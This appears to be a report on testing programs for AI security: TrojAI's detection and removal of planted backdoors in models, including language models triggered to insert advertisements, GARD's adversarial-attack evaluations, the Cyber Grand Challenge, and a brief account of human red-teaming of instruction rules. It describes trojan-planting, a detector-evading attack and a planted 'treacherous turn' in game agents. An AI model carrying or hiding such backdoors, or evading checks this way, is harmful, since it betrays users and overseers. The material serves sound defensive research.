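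Holding data back works better, as long as someone keeps producing more. NIST did this for Media Forensics, and TrojAI's testers built new collections of AI models for successive rounds. Holding data back is harder after a release. Moon and colleagues set aside recordings from two machines for a test whose rules they fixed in advance. The rules limited their own choices, but not those of researchers who had already worked with the recordings for years.

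A funder can also pay for a generator instead of a fixed dataset. After 1999, Lincoln Laboratory built one called LARIAT, which *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, presented as a way to simplify testing. *Xanthus* is a later tool for automating the collection of provenance recordings. Users can add new attacks to a generator, which helps keep its data from going stale. But any artifact in the generator will appear in everything it makes, so somebody still has to compare its output with real activity.

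A retirement date would warn newcomers not to use old data, but neither the Lincoln Laboratory recordings nor KDD Cup 1999 seems to have had one. Having a replacement ready by that date is harder than setting it. Researchers kept using the 1999 data after its faults were public because, as Mahoney and Chan explained, there was no better public alternative. Collections of real traffic had lost most of their useful content to privacy rules.

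Speech was an easier subject for shared data than intrusion detection. Listeners can usually agree on what a speaker said, and speakers aren't trying to defeat the software. Intrusion data needed experts to decide what counted as an attack, a realistic background to hide it in, and new attacks as old ones became familiar. This work costs money before and after release. McHugh thought many of the faults in the 1998 data might not have occurred if Lincoln Laboratory had had the funds for validation and pilot studies.

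## TrojAI: testing detectors on models with planted backdoors

The testers in IARPA's TrojAI program made new data throughout, so they never had to depend on one aging dataset as intrusion researchers did. Between 2020 and 2024 they built 27 collections of AI models, covering images, text, games and malware, and kept each collection's test models hidden from the teams. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to more kinds of models and to removing trojans as well as finding them. The final report by Reese and colleagues gives the fullest account of the results. Reese and colleagues ran the program, tested the detectors or built them, so they had an interest in its success, but they describe several failures candidly.

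### The threat

TrojAI assumed that a buyer gets a finished model from someone else and can't see its training data. The supplier might be a contractor, or a stranger who downloaded a popular model from a public site, trained a trojan into it and uploaded the result under a similar name.

The buyer has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and perhaps a few clean examples of its inputs. A detector has to use these to estimate the probability that the model contains a trojan. The program mostly left out defenses that inspect training data, since the buyer has none. It also left out trojans built into a model's architecture, which a buyer could find by comparing the design with published ones.

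### Planting a trojan

An attacker usually plants a trojan by adding a few misleading examples to the training data. Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe pictures of stop signs with yellow squares, labeled "speed limit sign". A model trained on these and many ordinary pictures learns to read signs correctly, except that it reads a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

TrojAI's first models worked in much the same way. The testers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and used a colored polygon as the trigger. If the polygon had always come with the wrong label, a model might have learned only to recognize polygons. So the testers also put the polygon on other kinds of sign and kept their correct labels, which meant the model had to learn that the polygon changed the label on only one kind of sign.

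Later triggers worked only in a certain place or color. Some changed the color of the whole image, like an Instagram filter, which made them harder to find for detectors that searched for a small patch. In one object-detection model, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still find the others. A game-playing agent avoided lava until it saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, and then walked into them.

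For language models, the testers began with fixed phrases that triggered fixed responses. These were too easy to detect, as the "mercury laboratory thermometer" trigger showed. The testers then trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a fictional product. The models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so the response was no longer fixed.

The testers generally kept a model only if it was accurate on clean inputs and any trojan in it fired reliably. They used 19,264 models in the tests and had another 28,235 that failed these checks or were surplus, which is roughly five trained models for every two used. NIST has also released the unused models, but the catalog entry, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, warns that they "should not be considered high quality".

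### From submission to score

Each detection round had a public set of labeled training models and a hidden set of test models. Most rounds also had a second hidden set, the holdout, for checking whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set.

A team packed its detector into a container, as in Media Forensics, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's system checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied the container to a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the others, and cut off the machine's network access. The detector then examined the hidden models one by one and returned the probability that each had a backdoor. NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard and sent the logs to the team, which could submit again after about twelve hours.

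The isolation protected the government computers, which were running code NIST hadn't inspected. It also protected the hidden models, because without a network connection the code couldn't send them to anyone.

Detectors had to run unattended on NIST's system. NIST considered giving teams the test models instead, which would have been easier for them because research software often needs its author to fix it when it crashes. But teams could then have studied the models themselves, and a person might have spotted a trojan from a model's odd answers. The test would have measured the researchers' ingenuity, while the program's goal was an automatic tool. To qualify for official results, a detector also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of similar models, so that it would still be useful after the round.

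The testers gradually reduced the number of training models, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in a language-model round in April 2024. They did this partly to make the test more realistic, since a buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of labeled models similar to the one they suspect.

### Detecting trojans from the weights

Training a trojan into a model changes its weights, and researchers can use weight analysis to look for the change without running the model. They start with models they know to be clean or trojaned, summarize the weights in each layer with statistics such as the average, extremes and spread, and train a classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier can then score an unfamiliar model in a single step.

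A method from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) shows why this can work. The last layer of an image classifier uses a separate row of weights to add up the evidence for each label. If a trigger can make the classifier label any picture a "speed limit sign", the row for that label has to respond to features from every kind of picture, and it accumulates large positive weights. The UCSD team added up the weights in each row and used a statistical test to check whether one total was an outlier.

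Comparing individual weights across models is harder, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. The 500th weight in one model then doesn't correspond to the 500th in another. One team got around this by sorting the weights in each layer by size. For models trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, sorting raised the detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. When models had started from the same pretrained network, their neurons were already lined up, and sorting only discarded information. For one such design, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

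Weight analysis is fast. One team's software scored a whole round of small malware classifiers in about ten minutes. But the method needs labeled models to learn from, and it gives the buyer a probability that a model contains a trojan without showing what the trojan does. It also tends to work less well on larger models, where a trojan can consist of tiny changes to many weights.

### Searching for the trigger

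Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the hidden behavior. For an image classifier, the basic procedure is:

1. Choose a label that the attacker might be aiming for, and collect clean images with other labels.
2. Add the same patch to all the images.
3. Calculate how each pixel in the patch should change to make the chosen label more likely, and change it slightly.
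4. Repeat this many times, with a penalty for large patches.
5. Do the same for other labels, and flag the model if one label needs an unusually small patch.

In symbols, the search for a label *t* tries to minimize

loss(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*), *t*) + λ|*m*|,

averaged over the clean images *x*. Here *f* is the model, *p* is the patch's pattern and *m* is a mask showing where the patch covers the image. The loss is small when the model gives the label *t*, and λ sets the penalty on the mask's size |*m*|. The penalty matters because a large enough patch will fool a clean model too.

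Searching every label fully takes a long time. A Purdue-led team's method, K-Arm, concentrated the search on labels whose patches were small or shrinking quickly, which cut the time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors took even longer to scan because a picture contains many objects and possible targets. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but the program allowed ten minutes. The team's ODSCAN software narrowed the search enough to finish in a few hundred seconds.

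Text poses a different problem, since a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. The Purdue team's PICCOLO software represented an unknown word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and those probabilities can change smoothly. It then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

Even this doesn't work well on large language models, because they accept too many possible phrases. The team's next method, BAIT, therefore searched for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It placed each item in the model's vocabulary after many unrelated prompts, as the first word of a possible response, and checked whether the model would continue with near certainty. This can work because training a model to give a fixed response links the words so strongly that the first can bring out the rest.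 BAIT averaged 0.98 in a test on 125 language models, against 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. It should have more trouble with the improvised advertisements, which have no fixed wording to recover.

Unlike weight analysis, trigger inversion can produce evidence that a person can examine, though it isn't always clear. In a competition outside TrojAI, researchers from the Software Engineering Institute recovered triggers from an image model and cleaned them up with an image generator. The organizers then asked 100 people to identify each trigger from eight choices. 92 percent correctly identified a clownfish, but only 3 percent identified an apple, which is below the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing.

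An attacker can also design a trojan to defeat the search for its trigger. Researchers at Indiana University, one of the institutions in the program, did this with an attack called GRASP. Ordinary trojans often still fire when the trigger is slightly wrong, so a search can find the trigger by gradually improving its guesses. GRASP made the trojan less likely to fire on an inexact trigger, which got it past detectors that rely on gradual improvement.

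### Results by round

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they list no score. The trigger-inversion scores include some from related methods, such as one that measured how strongly each part of a scene affected a game-playing agent's choices.

| Round | Task of the models | Test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
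|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| September 2021 | Answering questions from a text | 360 | 0.92 | – |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| December 2022 | Detecting malicious PDF files | 120 | – | 0.99 |
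| February 2023 | Finding objects, with more varied data | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Crossing a grid with lava | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions from a text | 240 | – | 0.97 |
| November 2023 | Detecting malicious Android apps | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detecting botnet traffic | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | General-purpose language models | 12 | 1.00 | – |

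Most of these scores are high, and in 2020 hardly any such detectors existed. But the scores don't show steady progress, because the task and the trojans changed from round to round. For example, in the first of the two object-detection rounds, all the models came from one dataset and two designs, and weight analysis and trigger inversion tied. In the second, the testers varied the datasets and designs, and weight analysis fell to 0.75 while trigger inversion hardly changed.

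### Overfitting and combined detectors

NIST checked for overfitting by running detectors from the February 2021 round on the training, test and holdout models. The detectors often did better on the public training models than on the hidden test and holdout models, so there was some overfitting. But they did about as well on the holdout models as on the test models, so teams had not learned the test set through repeated submissions. Researchers working with intrusion data could learn the test set because its labels were published.

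Detectors also became specialized to their own round. When NIST tested entries from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, UCSD's December 2020 entries did well on models from their own round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. The Purdue team's detectors became more general over time. Some of its February 2021 entries also did well on models from August 2020 and reasonably well on those from December 2020.

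Later analysis found that many detectors worked on new model designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. This is a serious weakness because an attacker chooses those settings and has no reason to match the testers' choices.

Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, probably because the teams' methods made different mistakes. The combinations improved scores on the test models, but their performance on the holdout models varied.

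### A perfect score on twelve models

In the April 2024 round, four teams had detectors that scored a ROC-AUC of 1.0, but the round had only 12 test models. If half had trojans, random guessing would rank them perfectly only once in 924 tries, so the detectors were clearly doing better than chance. But 12 models are too few to distinguish an excellent detector from a perfect one. If the scores of clean and trojaned models both followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.95 would still score 1.0 about two times in five.

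The task was also fairly easy, because models in this round tended to complete the trigger phrase after its first word and every trojan fired more than 95 percent of the time.

The testers then tried the four detectors on trojans that fired less reliably, taken from the same round. Such a trojan might still satisfy an attacker if many people use the model, because it would fire often enough. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. This follow-up used another 12 models, so a ROC-AUC from it could easily be off by 0.2. It shows that detectors with perfect scores can still differ greatly, but it is too small to establish how good each one is.

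A larger experiment was more encouraging. The original question-answering round of August 2023 had required trojans to score more than 0.75 on a measure of success. For the experiment, the testers collected models whose trojans mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and ran every team's submissions on them. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so less reliable trojans are not always harder to detect.

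### Probing a model's internal activity

The testers also studied whether a trojan can be detected while it is firing from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model calculates while processing a text. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read these activations. To build a probe, they took the average activations from texts that set off the trojan and subtracted the average from texts that did not. The result is a direction, and the further a new text's activations lie along it, the more likely the trojan is firing.

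The probes were tested on 40 models made for the April 2024 round, including some that had failed the round's entry requirements. The best probe for each trojan had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the testers had trained the response to come immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The signal was usually clear by about the fourth of 32 layers. Some of the harmless texts contained the last word of the trigger, so the probes couldn't succeed just by recognizing that word.

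The testers labeled each text by whether it contained the trigger and whether the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words), which required knowing both in advance. A buyer who knew both would already have found the trojan, so these numbers don't show that a probe could find an unknown one. The averages also slightly overstate the probes' performance, because the testers picked the best layer for each trojan using the same data they used for scoring.

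An attempt without such labels failed. The testers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, on a model with the trigger "playfully". They compared the trigger's features with those for a harmless word, "talkative", and couldn't identify any that belonged to the trojan.

### Natural trojans

Some models behave as if they had a trojan even though nobody planted one. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass will then work like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans, and an attacker who discovers one can use it.

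Trigger inversion finds natural triggers as readily as planted ones, which explains some of the program's false alarms. These false alarms were especially common in the August 2020 round, where the testers had not trained the models to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. The Purdue team wrote a filter, Ex-Ray, to tell natural triggers from planted ones. It first finds the internal features that distinguish two labels in ordinary images. If a suspected trigger works by changing mostly those same features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding the filter to three existing scanners improved their accuracy by 2 to 41 percent.

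Natural trojans also make the ground truth less certain. Testers label a model "clean" if they planted nothing in it, but it may still have a trigger. If a detector finds a small patch that reliably makes a clean model misread stop signs, that counts as a false alarm. A company about to put the model in a car would want to know about the patch, whether or not anyone planted it. Scoring by what the testers planted makes sense if the aim is to catch saboteurs, but it penalizes a detector for finding other dangerous faults.

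The testers also looked for a hidden behavior that could arise without an attacker. In what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", an AI system behaves well only until its overseers can no longer stop it. The testers built simple games whose rewards favored such a turn and trained agents in them. No agent developed the behavior on its own, but the testers could easily plant it. The games were too simple to rule out the behavior arising in a more capable system. The experiment does illustrate that planting an example of the behavior is much easier than finding a natural one to compare it with.

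### Removing a trojan

Discarding a suspicious model can be expensive, so the last rounds also tested mitigation, or stopping the trojan while keeping the model useful. A defender can refuse suspicious inputs, alter inputs to disrupt a possible trigger, or change the model itself. SEAM, a method that changes the model, retrains it on random labels until it loses both the ability to do its task and the trojan, then restores that ability by training it on a small set of correct examples.

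The program scored these methods by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan fires. If mitigation reduces ASR from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy falls from 90 to 81 percent, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so fidelity depends only on how much accuracy the model keeps.

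Mitigation worked quite well on traffic-sign classifiers. A method from SRI International that corrected the model's internal activations scored 0.94 in one part of the final report and 0.97 in another, while simple weight pruning scored 0.52. SRI trained its method on 288 similar classifiers, half of them trojaned, and few defenders would have such a collection.

Language models were much harder to treat. On the leaderboard in late December 2024, the entry with the best fidelity scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66 percent of the time after treatment. Another entry reduced this to 41 percent, but it also lowered the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge to 25 percent, about the score from guessing. An entry with the same name as NIST's example software had a fidelity of 0.45, although triggers still worked 76 percent of the time. Its average fidelity was probably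 that high largely because it left clean models almost unchanged.

Even a fidelity of 1.0 wouldn't prove that a model was safe. The testers could measure the attack success rate because they had planted the triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it still works, and a model may have more than one trigger. If the model was clean, the treatment may reduce its accuracy without any benefit. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can reduce the risk but can't guarantee that a trojan is gone.

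### Cost, participation and what came next

TrojAI's total cost does not seem to be public. The test computer had only six graphics processors, which NIST later replaced with four newer ones. Training the models, including the surplus ones, must have taken far more computing. NIST and three other organizations also supplied staff for the testing.

Language models made up only 194 of the models used, or 1 percent, but about a quarter of the data by size. The largest had 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the testers had the resources only to fine-tune existing models, not to train new ones from scratch. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters are growing faster than the defenses against trojans. They describe large language models as an unsolved security problem for which traditional detection is computationally infeasible. The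 perfect scores of April 2024 are compatible with this view, since they came from small models with fixed trigger phrases and responses.

Anyone could enter the leaderboard, but the program attracted less outside participation than its managers had hoped. Having to package software for NIST's machines may have deterred some people. The datasets seem to have reached more people, and Reese and colleagues say that researchers around the world have used them to develop new methods.

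The program manager called TrojAI influential before it ended, according to AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. The final report lists the teams' many publications, but that list doesn't show how much of the research protects models in use. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI seems to be ending too soon and that other, unnamed DARPA and IARPA programs plan to continue the work. They list many untested systems for those programs to study, including speech models, reasoning models and AI agents. IARPA's website still links to the leaderboard, the datasets and their documentation.

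### Conditions for using planted trojans

The testers could score detectors because they could specify a bad behavior in advance, train it into a model and confirm that it appeared when triggered. They also needed similar models without the behavior, which were harder to obtain than they had expected because of natural trojans, which arise without anyone planting them.

The testers needed many models, so each had to be inexpensive to make. They could vary the triggers and training settings across hundreds of small classifiers and learn which triggers and settings made detection fail. They had only 12 language models, too few to do much more than rank the teams.

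Detectors also had full access to the weights. Weight analysis requires them, and trigger inversion for images needs them to calculate how the output would change with each pixel. BAIT can work from a model's outputs alone, but those outputs must include the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

Finally, the planted trojans had to resemble a real attacker's. The testers made them more varied over the years but, unlike GRASP's developers, didn't design them to defeat the leading detectors.

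## Attack as part of the test: GARD and the Cyber Grand Challenge

Two DARPA programs went further than TrojAI by making attackers part of the test. In GARD, teams built defenses against inputs altered to fool AI models, and separate evaluators attacked those defenses. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven automated systems attacked one another's software while repairing their own.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

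An attack is fixed if the tester prepares it without regard to the defense. It is adaptive if the attacker studies the defense and designs the attack to get around it.

In the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, teams had to repair flawed programs, and the organizers tested each repair with attacks prepared for the original version. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), by the finalist Team Shellphish, describes a repair that left the flaw in place but added thousands of unused bytes to the program's memory, so that a prepared attack would fall short of its target. Tricks like this were "extremely effective" because the attacker had no chance to adjust. An attacker who had examined the padded program might have defeated the repair by sending more data.

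Fixed attacks are equally weak tests of defenses for AI models. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) calls an evaluation based only on non-adaptive attackers "of very limited utility". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defenses, mainly to check whether their developers had tested them properly. It accepts that some of the techniques may have merit, but only a strong adaptive test could establish that. Later work has generally found that defenses that withstand fixed attacks fail against skilled attackers who adapt to the defense.

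Adaptive tests make it harder for a funder to compare teams. The attacker has to do new work for each defense, so no two defenses face quite the same test. A defense may survive because it is strong, or because its attacker was unskilled or short of time.

### GARD's attackers and defenders

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described an arms race in which each new defense led to an attack that got past it. DARPA planned a 48-month program in three phases, with reviews twice a year. Several teams would develop defenses and the theory behind them, and one team would build a testbed, the software for running attacks against the defenses. No organization could win awards for both defense work and the testbed. A separate government evaluator would devise the scenarios and run the tests. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the defense teams.

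The scenarios varied in how much the attacker knew. A "white-box" attacker has the model's full details, including its weights. A "black-box" attacker can only send it inputs and observe the outputs, and a "blind" attacker can't even do that. DARPA scheduled black-box attacks for the second phase and white-box attacks for the third. Each phase also had to include at least one test in the physical world, where an attacker might put stickers on a street sign.

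GARD's attackers were less free than a real opponent would be. The program relied on published attacks, and DARPA ruled out developing new ones. The testbed team was to add attacks as researchers published them and adapt them to the scenarios, but under this plan no performer had the job of inventing an attack on a particular team's defense. An attack that uses the defended model's weights does adapt to some extent, but a determined attacker could also change the method of attack. The restriction meant that DARPA wasn't paying people to invent new ways of fooling AI systems, but it also made the test easier.

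### Measuring a defense under attack

GARD's two main measures compared a model's accuracy under four conditions: with no attack and no defense (*N*), under attack with no defense (*P*), under attack with an existing defense (*B*), and under attack with the new defense (*M*).

share of lost accuracy recovered = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

improvement over the existing defense = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

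Suppose an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 90 to 10 percent. An existing defense raises it to 30 percent and a new one to 70. The new defense recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, or 0.75, which is 3 times the 20 points the existing one recovers. These figures would meet the second-phase targets for images, which were 0.7 and 2. Now suppose an attacker studies the new defense and lowers the model's accuracy to 20 percent. The share recovered falls to 10/80, or about 0.13, though the defense hasn't changed.

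The third-phase targets for images were 0.95 and 3. For sound and video, DARPA wanted a hundredfold improvement over existing defenses. A defense can't recover much more than all the lost accuracy, so a new one could meet this target only where the existing one recovered about 1 percent or less. The target was therefore partly a guess about how bad existing defenses were.

DARPA also warned that teams could game a simpler measure, *N* − *M*, by pairing a weak attack with a weak defense. If an attack lowers accuracy only from 90 to 88 percent, a defense that does nothing appears to lose just two points.

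### GARD's tools and results

In 2021 GARD's researchers released their test software to the public. DARPA (2021) describes four parts:

- Armory, the testbed for running defenses against known attacks
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses that predated the program
- APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches
- a set of "test dummies" from Google Research, which are defenses with known faults for researchers to practice evaluating

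The test dummies are the most unusual of these because they train the evaluator. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD at the time, said that trust in a system often depends on knowing that "a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data" has tested it.

Shared software makes a careless test harder to excuse and lets other researchers repeat the result. But someone who runs the library's attacks at default settings is still using a fixed test.

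DARPA's *GARD*, the program's summary page, lists these tools but gives no robustness scores, so it doesn't show whether any team met the targets. The tools are better documented than the robustness results. DARPA had passed some of the program's technology to the Pentagon's AI office by March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

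### A tournament between machines

The Cyber Grand Challenge gave its attackers more freedom but in a much simpler setting. It began with 104 teams in 2014, according to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Twenty-eight reached the main qualifying event in June 2015, where their systems had 24 hours to analyze 131 flawed programs. Seven teams advanced to the final.

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. Programs use system calls to get services from an operating system. An ordinary operating system has hundreds of these calls, but DECREE had seven, which let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory and get random numbers. Programs couldn't store files. Many members of Team Shellphish thought this simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time. Because DECREE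 was so simple, success in the contest was only weak evidence that the competing systems could protect ordinary commercial software.

The August 2016 final ran on a network with no outside connection. The systems played 96 rounds with 82 pieces of custom software, each of which provided a network service and contained at least one planted flaw. DARPA gives the length of the final as about twelve hours, but the start and end times in *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's archive of the event, are nine hours and thirteen minutes apart.

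Every team started with the same version of a service. In each round a system could submit attacks on its opponents, a repaired version of its own service, or filters to block suspicious network traffic. An attack succeeded if it crashed the service in a controlled way or read four bytes from a protected area of its memory.

The organizers launched the attacks and installed the repairs themselves. Each repair took the service offline for one round, and opponents could download the new version and look for remaining flaws. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley 2018) describes this as testing security as it evolves, because attackers and defenders could learn from each other. Brumley is chief executive of ForAllSecure, which built the winning system, Mayhem.

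### Scoring one round

In each round, a team's score for each service was

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair broke the service, slowed it down or used too much memory. Security was 2 if no opponent broke in and 1 if any did. Evaluation, the attack score, was 1 plus the share of the six opponents the team broke into. The maximum was therefore 1 × 2 × 2 × 100, or 400 points.

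Suppose team A finds the flaw in one service and breaks into three of its six opponents, including team B. The table gives the scores of four of the seven teams for that service.

| Team | What happened | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Made no repair, and nobody broke in | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 300 |
| B | Made no repair, and A broke in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| C | Had a repair that stopped A but slowed the service | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 180 |
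| D | Was offline to install a repair | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If nobody had found the flaw, team B would have scored 200 points, more than team C and far more than team D. A team that repaired a service before any attack gave up 200 points because the service was offline for a round. A perfect repair then saved 100 points in each round in which an opponent would otherwise have broken in, so the team needed two such rounds to regain those points.

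In *House Rules* (2018), Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who helped design the scoring, report that teams broke into only 20 of the 82 services. A team that repaired all 82 in advance would have recovered its losses from downtime only if each of those 20 had faced about eight rounds of break-ins. That assumes perfect repairs, and real ones sometimes damaged the service.

### The outcome

Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. Xandra, from the University of Virginia and the company GrammaTech, won $1 million, and Team Shellphish's Mechanical Phish won $750,000. The figures below for points and break-ins come from Team Shellphish, and the ranks come from the University of Virginia.

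| System | Points | Services it broke into | Rank in defense | Rank in offense | Rank in availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

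The final order followed availability more closely than skill at attack or defense. Mayhem ranked sixth in both offense and defense. Jima ranked last in both but finished only 1,097 points behind Galactica, which ranked second in offense.

Mayhem's low offensive rank is partly due to a malfunction. In the first 49 rounds it broke into ten services, more than any other system. It then went offline for most of the second half and made no successful attack after round 49. Team Shellphish attributes the outage to a bug, and Dark Reading also reported a crash, although TechBeacon suggested that Mayhem might have decided further action was too risky. Mayhem still won by about 8,000 points, or 3 percent.

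### What the scoring rewarded

Team Shellphish repaired almost every service once because it expected attackers to break into about 70 percent of them. After the contest, it used the data to estimate what other strategies would have scored.

| Strategy | Estimated points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Repair almost everything (actual result) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack but never repair | 267,065 | 2nd |
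| Repair a service only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |

A team that connected its computers and did nothing else would have scored an estimated 95 percent of the winner's points and won $750,000. The estimate is fairly harsh on the idle team, because it assumes that once any team had broken into a service, the idle team would have suffered break-ins on that service for as long as the service stayed in the contest. But the idle team's real score might have been lower, because some attackers may have held back attacks that every opponent had already repaired against, and those attacks could have worked on an idle team.

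Mechanical Phish's third-place finish is less certain than the general result. All the teams ran identical software in the first round of each service, before anyone could install a repair, so any difference in availability was measurement error. Mechanical Phish's average availability in those rounds was 1.6 percentage points below the highest team average. Availability multiplies the whole score, and only 1.1 percent separated third place from fourth.

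*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites the idle team as evidence that reducing security to a single number can encourage bad security. The organizers had a reason to penalize repairs, since companies avoid updates that interrupt or slow their services. Brumley says that if a repair made a program more than 5 percent slower, Mayhem might do better to keep running the flawed original. But every service contained a planted flaw, and no team proved the flaw in 62 of the 82 services. A team that left those 62 unrepaired still received the full security score for them.

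The formula would have worked better with stronger attackers. If attackers had broken into every unrepaired service in every round, an idle team would have scored 100 points per service instead of the usual 200. The organizers had used a safer rule in the qualifying round: a team scored nothing on a program unless its repair stopped at least one reference attack written by the program's author. They dropped these attacks from the final because they expected teams to keep changing their software, which would make them useless. Price and colleagues now think that keeping the reference attacks might have given teams more reason to defend themselves.

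Mike Walker, DARPA's program manager, said the contest had given "clear proof of principle" that automated defense at machine speed is possible, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The idle team's score doesn't refute this, because seven systems had found and repaired flaws in unfamiliar software without human help. But the ranking is poor evidence of which system did this best.

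### What attackers add to a fixed test

Live opponents did things the organizers hadn't planned. Xandra found a flaw that nobody had planted, according to TechBeacon. One team put a decoy flaw into most of its repaired programs. The decoy was easy to find but impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. Another team's attacks first scored and then kept the victim's processor busy, which could lower the victim's availability on other services. Price and colleagues did not measure the size of this effect.

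The contest produced less adaptation than its rules allowed, which shows that attackers with access to a defense won't necessarily study it. Teams could examine each other's repairs, but Team Shellphish avoided running its heavier analysis on them because a rival could easily have added code to crash or slow its tools. It knew of no other team that ran such analysis. Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that another team's repair had accidentally introduced.

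Human attackers can also keep trying. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers tried to make language models break rules about whose instructions to follow, and refined their attacks as they went. Against GPT-5-Mini, they averaged 33 attempts per task and succeeded at 36 percent of their tasks. Against a version with extra training to resist such attacks, they averaged 52 attempts and succeeded at 12 percent. Only about 0.4 percent of attempts on the version with extra training worked, so a test with one attempt per task would have missed most of the weaknesses the workers found.

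An attacker's findings can also be useful after the live test if someone records them. DARPA released all the code that the systems produced in the Cyber Grand Challenge final so that others could study it (DARPA, 2016). But recorded attacks become a fixed test, as the red team's attacks did in Transparent Computing.

### What attackers cost

DARPA spent $55 million on the Cyber Grand Challenge, according to Reuters' *Geeks Win Millions for Teaching Computers to Battle Each Other*. The three prizes in the final made up about 7 percent of that. The contest also needed an operating system, custom software with known flaws, thousands of automatic tests for each program, and computers for the finalists. Apart from these prizes, Shellphish, which had entered without DARPA funding, received $750,000 for qualifying so that it could build its system for the final.

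Paying people to attack a finished model can be much cheaper. *IH-Challenge* offered a separate bounty for each combination of a model and a type of task. Each bounty grew by $30 for every worker assigned to that combination and was usually $510. For two models and 19 types of task, bounties of that size would total about $19,000, plus the workers' base pay. That sum isn't directly comparable with DARPA's, because DARPA was also paying for new technology, while *IH-Challenge* tested existing models.

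In the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA withheld the exact formula for measuring performance so that teams couldn't game it, and Team Shellphish complained of "an astonishing amount of uncertainty" about repairs. Most finalists avoided network filters, partly because they couldn't predict the penalty for slowing traffic. Price and colleagues concluded that organizers should tell competitors clearly what they are measuring.

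### Conditions for using attackers

The first requirement is rules of engagement that protect the test without making the attacks unrealistically weak. The Cyber Grand Challenge limited each team to ten launches per round against each opponent's copy of a service, so that no team could win by flooding a rival with traffic. GARD's rule against new attacks was much more restrictive. In the later AI Cyber Challenge, teams didn't attack each other's software, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025).

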